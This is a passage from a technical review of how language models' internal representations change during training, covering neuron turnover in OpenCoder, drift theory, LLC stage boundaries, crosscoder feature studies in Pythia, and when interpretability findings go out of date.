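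Under the first version of the rule, twelve constructs seemed to settle together at 1.527 trillion tokens, which looked like a boundary. But training ends soon after that point, so the last checkpoints can be compared only with near neighbours, and sets that are closer in time overlap more. Wilam had fixed the hypothesis in advance but corrected the rule after seeing this, and the common date disappeared.

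### Neurons that leave and come back

Only 14% of the carriers measured at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Removing the old set from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. Wilam's conclusion that the old set cannot be told apart from a random one is correct for the typical construct, but for four of the 14 constructs tested, removing the old set raised the loss more than removing any of the 320 random sets. By chance, about 0.04 of the 14 would be expected to show this result. Some old sets therefore still affected the loss, perhaps through the members that were still carriers.

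The information stayed easy to read. At the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran linear probes, they could tell whether a word was in its role with a median accuracy of 0.998 to 0.999. Wilam fitted new probes at each checkpoint, so this accuracy shows that the information was present but not that it stayed in the same place.

Of 18 million departures from a carrier set, 57% ended in the neuron's return, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. Small movements across the 5% line explain few of these cases, since in 92.5% of departures the neuron's response fell by more than the difference between the two batteries. Although many neurons returned, the old sets never reassembled. Wilam infers that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that the current carriers are a changing sample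 from it. If so, the pool persists through training and is larger than the carrier set at any single checkpoint.

The change also had a direction in at least one respect. The model has separate tokens for an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of a line. At the first checkpoint, the carrier sets of the two kinds of loop overlapped by 44% of the maximum the noise allows. By the end this had risen to 59%, so the model had moved slowly towards treating the two as the same construct.

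### Moving without changing the loss

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out a possible cause. Their network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $U$ and then by a matrix $W$, and learns to reproduce the input. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$WU=(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)$$

so replacing $W$ with $WQ$ and $U$ with $Q^{-1}U$ leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden activity changes from $Ux$ to $Q^{-1}Ux$. A small penalty on large weights restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. The best solutions then form a continuous surface, and movement along it rotates the hidden representation.

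Training on one example at a time makes the gradient noisy. If the noise pushes the weights off the surface of constant loss, the loss rises and later steps push them back. Movement along the surface doesn't change the loss, so nothing corrects it and the weights wander. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, a fixed decoder fitted to the initial representation quickly fails during such a random walk, although the network still computes the same function.

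The derivation predicts that drift in OpenCoder should be slower for inputs the model sees often. Wilam found no sign of this. Across 19 early checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers kept was −0.07. The derivation also predicts that drift should slow when the learning rate falls. Wilam checked this on a separate branch of the training run, from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, in which the learning rate decayed. Carrier change slowed for all 169 constructs, but the training data mix changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

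Wilam also measured how far the weights of one layer moved. If each step moved a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ in a random direction, $D$ steps would move it about $\eta\sqrt{D}$. This estimate assumes a common type of optimizer called Adam, since OpenCoder's release does not state which one its developers used. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training but only 30% late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out, as if the weights were moving within a shrinking region.

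Free wandering therefore doesn't fit the data well. Wilam prefers the explanation that many sets of neurons can implement the same function, and that noise moves the model among them within limits. This explanation fits the stable loss, the returning neurons and the shrinking walk. But Wilam proposed it after seeing the results, and it makes few predictions that could have failed. It also doesn't explain what sets the limits or why they tighten. There was only weak support for a rival explanation, that newly learned constructs push out the old carriers. Constructs turned over slightly more when other carrier sets were growing (a rank correlation of 0.09).

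Drift along flat directions can eventually stop. *Learning the identity* (2026) analyses a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose average loss is lowest wherever $ab=1$. If the training targets are noisy, the variance of the gradient along this curve is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). Gradient descent drifts slowly along the curve and settles at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the variance is lowest.

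### Degeneracy gives drift its room

The flat directions that allow drift also lower the LLC. Suppose the network of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov has two inputs, two outputs and three hidden units, giving 12 weights. Their formula gives a three-dimensional surface of solutions. The loss is quadratic in the other nine directions, so the LLC is 9/2 = 4.5, compared with 6 if no direction were flat. With ten hidden units and 40 weights, the surface has 17 dimensions and the LLC is 11.5 instead of 20.

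Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the loss, so networks that differ only by a rotation have the same local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC curve could therefore stay flat while every hidden unit changed its role. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that a plateau marks a pause in internal change.

Drift can also lower the LLC where the set of best solutions is less uniform. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies noisy gradient descent with a very small learning rate. One example is the loss $w_1^4w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes. The LLC is 1/2 along the axis where $w_2=0$, because the loss is quadratic in $w_2$ there, and 1/4 along the axis where $w_1=0$. According to Larsson's calculation, weights that start on the first axis wander along it until they reach the origin, then move onto the second axis and stay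 there. This suggests how a network's LLC could fall while its loss stays constant. In stage LR4 of the regression transformer, the LLC fell while the loss stayed nearly constant. Larsson derives the likely limiting behaviour but does not prove that the process converges to it.

This does not apply directly to OpenCoder, because rotating the hidden neurons of an MLP layer normally changes what the layer computes. In OpenCoder's MLP layers, one can double one set of weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it without changing the output. But this also doubles the neuron's normal variation, so its standardized response stays the same, and so does whether it belongs to the carrier set. Any flat directions behind the turnover must therefore come from some other redundancy, such as neurons with overlapping functions, and may be only approximately flat. Wilam did not estimate the LLC,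 so nobody has checked whether models or periods with a lower LLC show more drift.

### Facts in a larger model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found even faster turnover in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, a study of factual knowledge. They tested OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 906 pairs such as a country and its capital. They scored each MLP neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer, then compared the top 1% at successive checkpoints. The overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by neurons in either set, peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. At 4.9%, only about 9% of the neurons in one set were also in the next.

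These neurons were important while they were in the top 1%. Removing them cut the share of questions with the right answer among the model's ten most likely tokens by an average of 96%. So high turnover is not limited to neurons chosen by how strongly they respond, which is Wilam's method. However, the study didn't use a duplicate set of prompts to measure how much of the turnover is noise. The late checkpoints also seem to be further apart than the early ones, which could explain why the overlap fell in this study, whereas Wilam found that change slowed down.

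The same study found the opposite pattern in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In OLMoE, the overlap between successive sets rose to 44.2% by the end of training. The two models were trained on different data, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) also found that neurons kept reorganizing inside the experts even while the ranking of the experts was fairly stable. The correlation between neurons' importance at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE, another mixture-of-experts model. Whether a model looks stable can therefore depend on whether one compares experts or neurons.

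### Consolidation and the limits of the record

Other researchers have reported consolidation, meaning that features become more stable during training. Wilam argues that this doesn't conflict with drift because the findings concern features rather than individual neurons. A feature learned from many neurons' activity can stay the same while the neurons that respond most strongly to it change, much as a mouse's position can still be read from its brain activity when the neurons encoding it change. This is plausible, but a proper test would track both the features and their strongest-responding neurons in the same checkpoints.

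The agreement circuit in Pythia is harder to reconcile with drift because its few dozen neurons mostly stayed in place. In OpenCoder, carrier sets of about 740 neurons did not settle, but these sets are still many times larger than the agreement circuit. A large changing set could contain a small stable core that barely affects the turnover figures.

Wilam's results come from one training run of one model, using artificial Python prompts and single neurons as the unit of analysis. The 5% cutoff is a choice, and about a third of the neurons that leave a set remain close to it. Change also slowed on the branch with a decaying learning rate. Developers commonly lower the learning rate at the end of training, so a finished model may be changing much less than OpenCoder was under a constant rate.

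The record also starts too late to test the boundaries described earlier. All four stage boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' language model came before 2 billion tokens, and OpenCoder's first checkpoint is at 4.19 billion. By then, 167 of the 169 constructs had at least half of their response (measured by squared size) in 5% of the neurons. The checkpoints are at least 4.19 billion tokens apart, so a sudden change lasting a billion tokens could begin and end between two of them. The evidence shows that change continued without a detectable stop, but not that it was smooth. Medians over the 169 constructs could also hide sudden changes that different constructs underwent at different times.

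Wilam proposes training a model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, and saving checkpoints early enough to see the carrier sets form. Estimating the LLC at those checkpoints would also show whether turnover speeds up near a stage boundary.

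## Whether stage boundaries are where concepts are rebuilt

If models rebuild their concepts at stage boundaries, features and the roles of parts should change faster there than at other times. The comparison must be with other moments of the same run, because change inside a network is fastest early in training. All four boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' language model fall within the first 34% of its steps, and anyone who placed four boundaries at random in that stretch would find plenty of change around them. So a positive answer needs more change near LLC plateaus than at matched times away from them, meaning times that are about as early and have a similar learning rate and a similar fall in loss. (What makes a concept the same concept is a philosophical question. Here it is enough that the same probe, feature or intervention keeps working.)

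Singular learning theory does not actually predict a positive answer. At a plateau, the learner should be sitting at one solution, so most of the rebuilding should happen between plateaus, in the middle of a stage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* makes this precise for one kind of measurement, the influence of one training example on another. Influence is the change in the expected loss on example $j$ when example $i$ gets slightly more weight. Like a susceptibility, it equals minus a covariance, here between the losses on the two examples. Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions $U$ and $V$, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu$ be the average loss on an example under one of them. The covariance then contains the term

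$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

If both losses differ by 1 nat between the two solutions, this term is 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split and 0.01 when 99% of it is on one solution. Influence should therefore peak halfway through a transition, most strongly for examples on which the two solutions disagree.

The paper tests this in a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Giving the dog example more weight helps the network learn about the sparrow during the first step but hinders that learning during the second. The influence of examples peaks when the network's representations branch, and leaving an example out of training does the most damage when its influence peaks. These results support stagewise learning, but they indicate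 that concepts are rebuilt between the plateaus.

### No run with both measurements

No published run appears to have both an LLC curve divided into stages and a feature dictionary that covers its checkpoints. The closest case is the two-layer language model that Wang and colleagues used for their token maps. They report that average susceptibilities changed rapidly from step 900 to step 9,000, as word-starting and word-ending tokens moved to opposite ends of the map. That period contains nearly all of LM2, all of LM3 and the boundary between them, so the result doesn't show whether the change was concentrated at the boundary. Susceptibilities also come from the same kind of sampled weights as the LLC, so one sampling error could affect both.

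The list-sorting study comes close in another way, since it tracked both the LLC and the roles of individual heads, which turned out to be only loosely connected. For larger models, some of the data may already exist. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of Pythia models, and other groups have tracked features during training in the same model family, but nobody seems to have compared the two sets of results.

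*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, also notes that researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

### When features form in Pythia

Crosscoders give the most direct evidence of when features form. A crosscoder compresses the activations that many checkpoints produce on the same token into one short list of active features shared by all the checkpoints. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from this list, using a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, a penalty during the crosscoder's training shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present, and a change in its angle between checkpoints shows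 that the feature has rotated.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. Some features are already present in the untrained network and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, some abruptly and some slowly. Most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms then and lasts that long must persist through nearly all the rest of training.

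Before step 1,000, the model mostly learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly approach those frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value that such frequencies allow. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase, and the later period the feature learning phase. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the boundary at 900 steps also comes when the model has finished learning bigrams. This makes the turning point in Pythia the best candidate for a match between a stage boundary and a change in features, although nobody has shown that Pythia's LLC has a plateau there. (The similar step numbers are a coincidence, since Pythia sees about 20 times as many tokens per step.)

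The same study reports that feature directions from before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, whereas later directions rotate only gradually. This result fits concepts forming for the first time just as well as it fits existing concepts being rebuilt. The measurement covers features that emerge during training, and most of these barely exist before step 1,000. The direction of a vector with almost no length is mostly noise, and two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

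Crosscoders can also misrepresent a feature that begins to respond to different inputs. Because all checkpoints share one list of activations, the change would probably look like one feature fading and another forming. Ge and colleagues argue that the training objective discourages splitting a feature that stays the same, and they saw such splits only rarely.

Later features don't all appear at the same point in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. A feature dictionary and a head score can therefore give very different dates for what people loosely call the same concept.

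Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found a much later surge in Pythia-12B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint and counted how many of its labelled concepts were active at earlier ones. Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share dropped by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. They suggest that the dip may be a reorganization, or a period when training was less effective. However, an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint can detect a concept only in roughly its final direction. A concept stored along a different direction at an earlier checkpoint would count as missing, so these dates may reflect when features reached their final directions more than when they formed.

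### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Internal change also continues when behaviour does not reflect it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level.

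They measured a feature's importance by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without it. They then divided its importance at each of three checkpoints by its total over all three. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the first of these checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. In general, importance shifted from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical groups, and part of this shift came after accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages, and this sharing also increased between two checkpoints with similar accuracy.

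This is good evidence that a model can keep changing internally while its accuracy is flat. It can't show whether the change was sudden, because more than 98% of the training run falls between the last two Pythia checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

### Learning a concept and learning to express it

Some apparent concept formation may only be a model learning to express what it already encodes. A model scores each token by multiplying the last residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row per token. The readout also changes during training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints and computed six measures of change, such as how far the feature directions had rotated.

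In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the six measures peak together between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether this could be chance, He and colleagues shifted each measure's record in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This preserves the shape of each record but destroys any alignment between them. The peaks in the real data aligned more strongly than chance would predict, with $p=0.005$ in the two smaller models and $p=0.04$ in the largest. In OLMo-2-7B, the strongest window came 1% to 3% of the way through training, but the alignment was not significant ($p=0.12$).

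By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own verb predictions were still at chance, so the readout lagged behind the hidden states. This lag may help explain why the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied all favoured singular verbs at that step. In an experiment with 31-million-parameter models, raising only the readout's learning rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

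Researchers compute the LLC from the loss, which depends partly on the readout. A stage boundary marked by a plateau early in training could therefore reflect a change in how the model expresses its concepts, with little change in the concepts themselves. The window in Pythia also contains the end of learning-rate warm-up, at step 1,430. Halving the warm-up did not shift the readout's development in the small models, but it could still affect other parts of the network or the LLC.

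### A preference that reverses while the loss falls

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives the best account so far of an internal role that reverses during training. It uses indirect object identification prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, Pythia ranks "John" above the correct "Mary". Accuracy in choosing between the two names is lowest at step 2,000 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, and step 2,850 in a separately trained 160M model.

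At its lowest point, Pythia-160M chooses the correct name in only 31.7% of cases. The model gives both names a low probability there (2.4% for the wrong one and 1.2% for the right one), but its preference for the wrong one is reliable. The preference appeared in all nine further training runs, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, and also with new names and sentences. Meanwhile, Pythia-160M's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the overall loss would not have alerted a researcher to the failure.

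To find where the preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin disrupted one position in the prompt at a time by replacing its residual stream in layers 3 to 5 with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the effect on the name gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct name's probability to the repeated name's. Without disruption, the gap is −0.753 at the floor and 3.790 at the end of training.

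| Position disrupted in Pythia-160M | Effect at the floor | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The second "John" is the only position where the effect of disruption changes sign. Disrupting it at the floor is enough to make the model prefer the correct name on average, while disrupting it at the end of training destroys the model's preference for the correct name. Inserting the activation from a prompt with a different name at that position gives almost the same numbers. Disrupting the token after the first "John" does slightly more damage at the end of training, so the large late effect is not specific to the second "John". The early effect is the one that needs explaining, because the model initially does better without the information at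 that position.

Dahiya and Blondin trace the early failure to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name. They selected the heads on one group of prompts, then tested them on others by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. This raised the name gap by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, 0.285 in 410M and 0.381 in 1B. When they changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, so the heads do copy the specific name they read.

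In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 8 that helps correct the problem develops later. In the finished model, it attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. The head gives that position less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% by the end of training. When the researchers transplanted only the head's final weights into the model at the floor, the name gap rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the improvement the model would otherwise make over the rest of training. The corresponding transplants recovered 68% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B.

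The reversal therefore looks at least partly like an addition, because inserting one new part among the old ones is enough to turn a wrong preference into a right one on most prompts. It would still invalidate an interpretability finding, since "the information at the second mention favours the repeated name" is true at step 2,000 and false at the end of training. Tigges and colleagues began testing the algorithm's stability too late in training to see this change.

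Similar reversals occur in larger Pythia models, in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo-1B, though in OLMo the early benefit is tiny (+0.045, compared with −5.137 at the end). Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models use the same heads, and they leave open why copying develops first. The case is suggestive about stage boundaries because a head took up its role within 1,000 steps. But Dahiya and Blondin did not measure the LLC, and Pythia's checkpoints in this part of training, which are 1,000 steps apart, are too sparse to locate a short plateau.

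### A solution that appears and then fades

The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues seem to replace one whole solution with another, first approaching ridge regression and then specializing in the training lists. Each training sequence of inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$ uses one of $M$ fixed coefficient lists $t_1,\dots,t_M$. A model that has memorized these lists can weigh each one by how well it fits the sequence so far:

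$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output noise. Ridge regression instead fits new coefficients to the sequence and penalizes large ones.

The detour through ridge regression was clear with 16 to 128 lists. With very few lists, the transformers went straight to the specialized solution, and with 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. The LLC estimates fit the theory's account of the detour, since the LLC of the specialized solution rises with the number of lists and overtakes that of ridge regression around the number at which the detour first appears. But under the same theory, the transformers should always leave ridge regression for the specialized solution eventually, and the researchers have no firm explanation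 for why they didn't with many lists.

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models, so nobody knows whether the LLC curve plateaus when a transformer turns away from ridge regression. They also identified the two solutions mostly from the models' predictions and did not analyze the mechanisms. Still, the system is a useful check on any method meant to detect rebuilding, because the turn can be dated without the LLC, by the step at which the loss on new lists is lowest.

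### Breakthroughs hidden by an average

Many abrupt changes at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately, and they divide its change in loss among directions in weight space. To first order, the share of a direction $b$ between two checkpoints with weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ is

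$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

which is the slope of the example's loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along $b$. (The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature.) They then group examples whose curves along the same direction look alike.

In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, POLCA recovered the skill of carrying a digit. In its best group, 97.3% of the examples involved a carry, while grouping by ordinary loss curves gave at most 51.4%. 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, some groups matched grammatical constructions, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

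The carrying result is persuasive because the researchers could check it against known labels. The count of breakthroughs is weaker evidence for sudden learning, because Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure shows that many groups reach this point late in training, but not how sharp the change is. Still, the study gives a good reason not to read too much into any single curve for a whole model, including the LLC. If hundreds of skills each went through a small transition at a different time, the LLC could rise smoothly too.

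### What the LLC cannot register

Even an exact LLC curve could not answer the question alone. The LLC does not change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. Cullen and colleagues count this as an advantage over Hessian-based measures, but it also means the LLC cannot detect some kinds of reorganization.

Suppose hidden unit 17 of a network responds to plural nouns and unit 40 responds to brackets. If all the weights into and out of the two units are swapped, the network still computes the same function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. The volume of low-loss weights around the new setting is the same at every tolerance, and so is the LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland rely on this kind of symmetry to calculate exact values for their benchmark. A better sampler would not reveal the swap, since swapping also preserves distances between weight settings.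 But unit 17 now responds to brackets instead of plural nouns, and a probe that reads these hidden units would fail unless someone swapped its weights too.

A network can make such a swap gradually. Suppose it has a spare unit whose output weights are zero. The spare unit's input weights can change to match those of unit 17 without affecting the loss, because the spare unit does not yet contribute to the network's output. The output weights of unit 17 can then shrink while those of the spare unit grow by the same amount, and the loss stays constant throughout. The LLC may change during this process, but it is the same before and after. During the rotations possible in linear networks, the LLC stays constant. A flat curve therefore does not show that the weights stayed the same.

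A jump in the curve is ambiguous for a similar reason. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, going from five represented inputs to six raises the LLC by 1.5. The inputs are interchangeable, so the rise is 1.5 whichever of them the network had been ignoring. The size of the rise indicates how many new constraints the weights have to satisfy, but does not identify the concept those constraints serve.

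Computing the LLC on selected text can narrow this down a little. In their study of the refined LLC, Wang and colleagues recomputed the whole-model curve for the two-layer language model on several datasets. Most of the curves kept the same broad stages. For some datasets, the fall in LM3 came earlier, from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. For others, including children's stories and computer code, the fall flattened out. That fall fixes two of the four boundaries, so their position, and perhaps their existence, depends on the text used to measure the loss.

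### An experiment that would decide

The two-layer language model would be a good place to start, because its stages are known and it is small enough to retrain. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several copies with different batch sizes and context lengths, which should make induction heads form at different times. Save checkpoints at equal intervals of the logarithm of the training step.
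2. Place the stage boundaries from the LLC alone, with the smoothing and tolerance fixed in advance. Keep only those boundaries that appear with two different samplers and several tether strengths.
3. Measure internal change between neighbouring checkpoints in two ways. One is a crosscoder that covers the whole run. The other is a fixed set of interventions, such as disrupting one position in a prompt or replacing the output of one head.
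4. Compare the rate of change near the boundaries with the rate at matched times, then slide the boundaries along the run together, as He and colleagues did with their measures, to see how often chance would do as well.

If every run had the same settings, a burst of change at step 900 could fall on a boundary in all five runs for reasons unrelated to the LLC, such as the order in which any model learns language. If the boundaries move between runs and the bursts move with them, coincidence is a poor explanation. For example, if the neighbourhoods of the boundaries cover 40% of each run, one burst would land in them by chance 40% of the time, but five independent bursts would all do so only about 1% of the time.

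Researchers also need to estimate the noise in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed and found that, in one case, only 30% of the features were shared. Researchers therefore need at least two crosscoders per run, so that they can subtract the disagreement between the crosscoders from the apparent change in the model.

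Researchers also need to decide beforehand how wide a boundary is. Neighbourhoods that reach just 15% to either side of steps 6,500 and 8,500 would overlap in the middle of LM3, leaving none of that stage for comparison.

The results would distinguish between the views as follows:

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Change peaks at the plateaus | Stage boundaries are where concepts are rebuilt |
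| Change dips at the plateaus and peaks between them | The model moves between stable solutions, as in the singular learning process |
| The rate of change has no relation to the plateaus | Internal change is continuous, or at least the LLC does not track it |
| Lists of neurons and heads go out of date, but interventions on the algorithm keep their effects | The mechanism outlasts its parts |

The last result could occur together with any of the others, since it concerns which kind of finding survives and not when change happens.

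Estimating the LLC would take most of the computing time. Hoogland and colleagues needed 200 GPU-hours for one run. At that rate, five runs with one sampler would take about six weeks on a single A100, and a second sampler would roughly double that. The same procedure should also be tested on a regression transformer that approaches ridge regression and then moves away from it. If the procedure misses this replacement, whose timing is already known, a negative result in the language model would be weak evidence.

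## Which interpretability findings to recheck, and when

We don't yet know whether stage boundaries are good times to recheck findings, because no one has tracked both features and the LLC through the same training run. Researchers still have to decide which older findings to rely on, and that depends mostly on what each finding refers to. Much of the direct evidence comes from post-training, the further training that turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant. Post-training is a convenient test because its starting point is known.

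### Neurons and circuits

Lists of neurons tend to go out of date fastest, as the carrier sets in OpenCoder did. Small sets chosen for their causal effect, such as Pythia's agreement neurons, can last much longer once they have formed. Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description because it captures a detail of one implementation. They want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across checkpoints and random seeds.

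In one case, the history of a network changed the meaning of a finding. Some neurons respond to only one of the classes a network has to tell apart, and researchers once hoped that these selective neurons would make networks easy to interpret. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos then found that such neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later explained why. The selectivity is left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network would measure the selectivity correctly but could easily mistake it for part of how the network works.

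Training can also replace heads and the connections between them. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a drastic case, in which developers retrain an autoregressive model as a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models before and after this change. For each task and model, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effect. The table shows approximately how many of these connections the old and new models share, and the average layer at which the important computation takes place.

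| Task | Original model | Shared connections | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Qwen2.5 | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | Qwen2.5 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
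| Filling in a missing phrase | Qwen2.5 | 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves a mechanism if the task depends only on earlier text, and reorganizes it if the task involves the whole sequence. The mechanisms' depths support this conclusion in both model families. The shared connections don't, because the Qwen-based pair shares more of them for filling in phrases than for indirect object identification, and the LLaMA-based pair shares only about a tenth of them for the greater-than task.

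For indirect object identification, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The shared connections probably had larger estimated effects already, so this comparison may exaggerate how much sharing matters. The retraining changed the objective, the data and the way the models generate text at the same time, so it is unclear which of these changes moved the computation.

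The same retraining can thus leave one circuit partly usable as a guide to the new model and another almost useless. A description of a circuit's algorithm might still hold, as the three-step account of indirect object identification did in Pythia after many of the heads had changed. Kong and colleagues did not reconstruct the algorithms, so the move to earlier layers doesn't show whether the method of solving Countdown changed too.

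### Features and steering directions

A finding about a feature involves two claims, that certain inputs activate it and that the network encodes it along a certain direction. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues tested both claims in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matched features across checkpoints that fired similarly on the same tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of the checkpoints. At step 1,000, these features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary of Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features (0.90).

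A feature's label may therefore be correct long before its direction is useful. But the team selected these features because their activity was stable, which partly guarantees the first result. Most other features did not last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the most widely spread activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the least. A feature counts as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens, so some narrow features that seemed to die may only have fallen below this limit.

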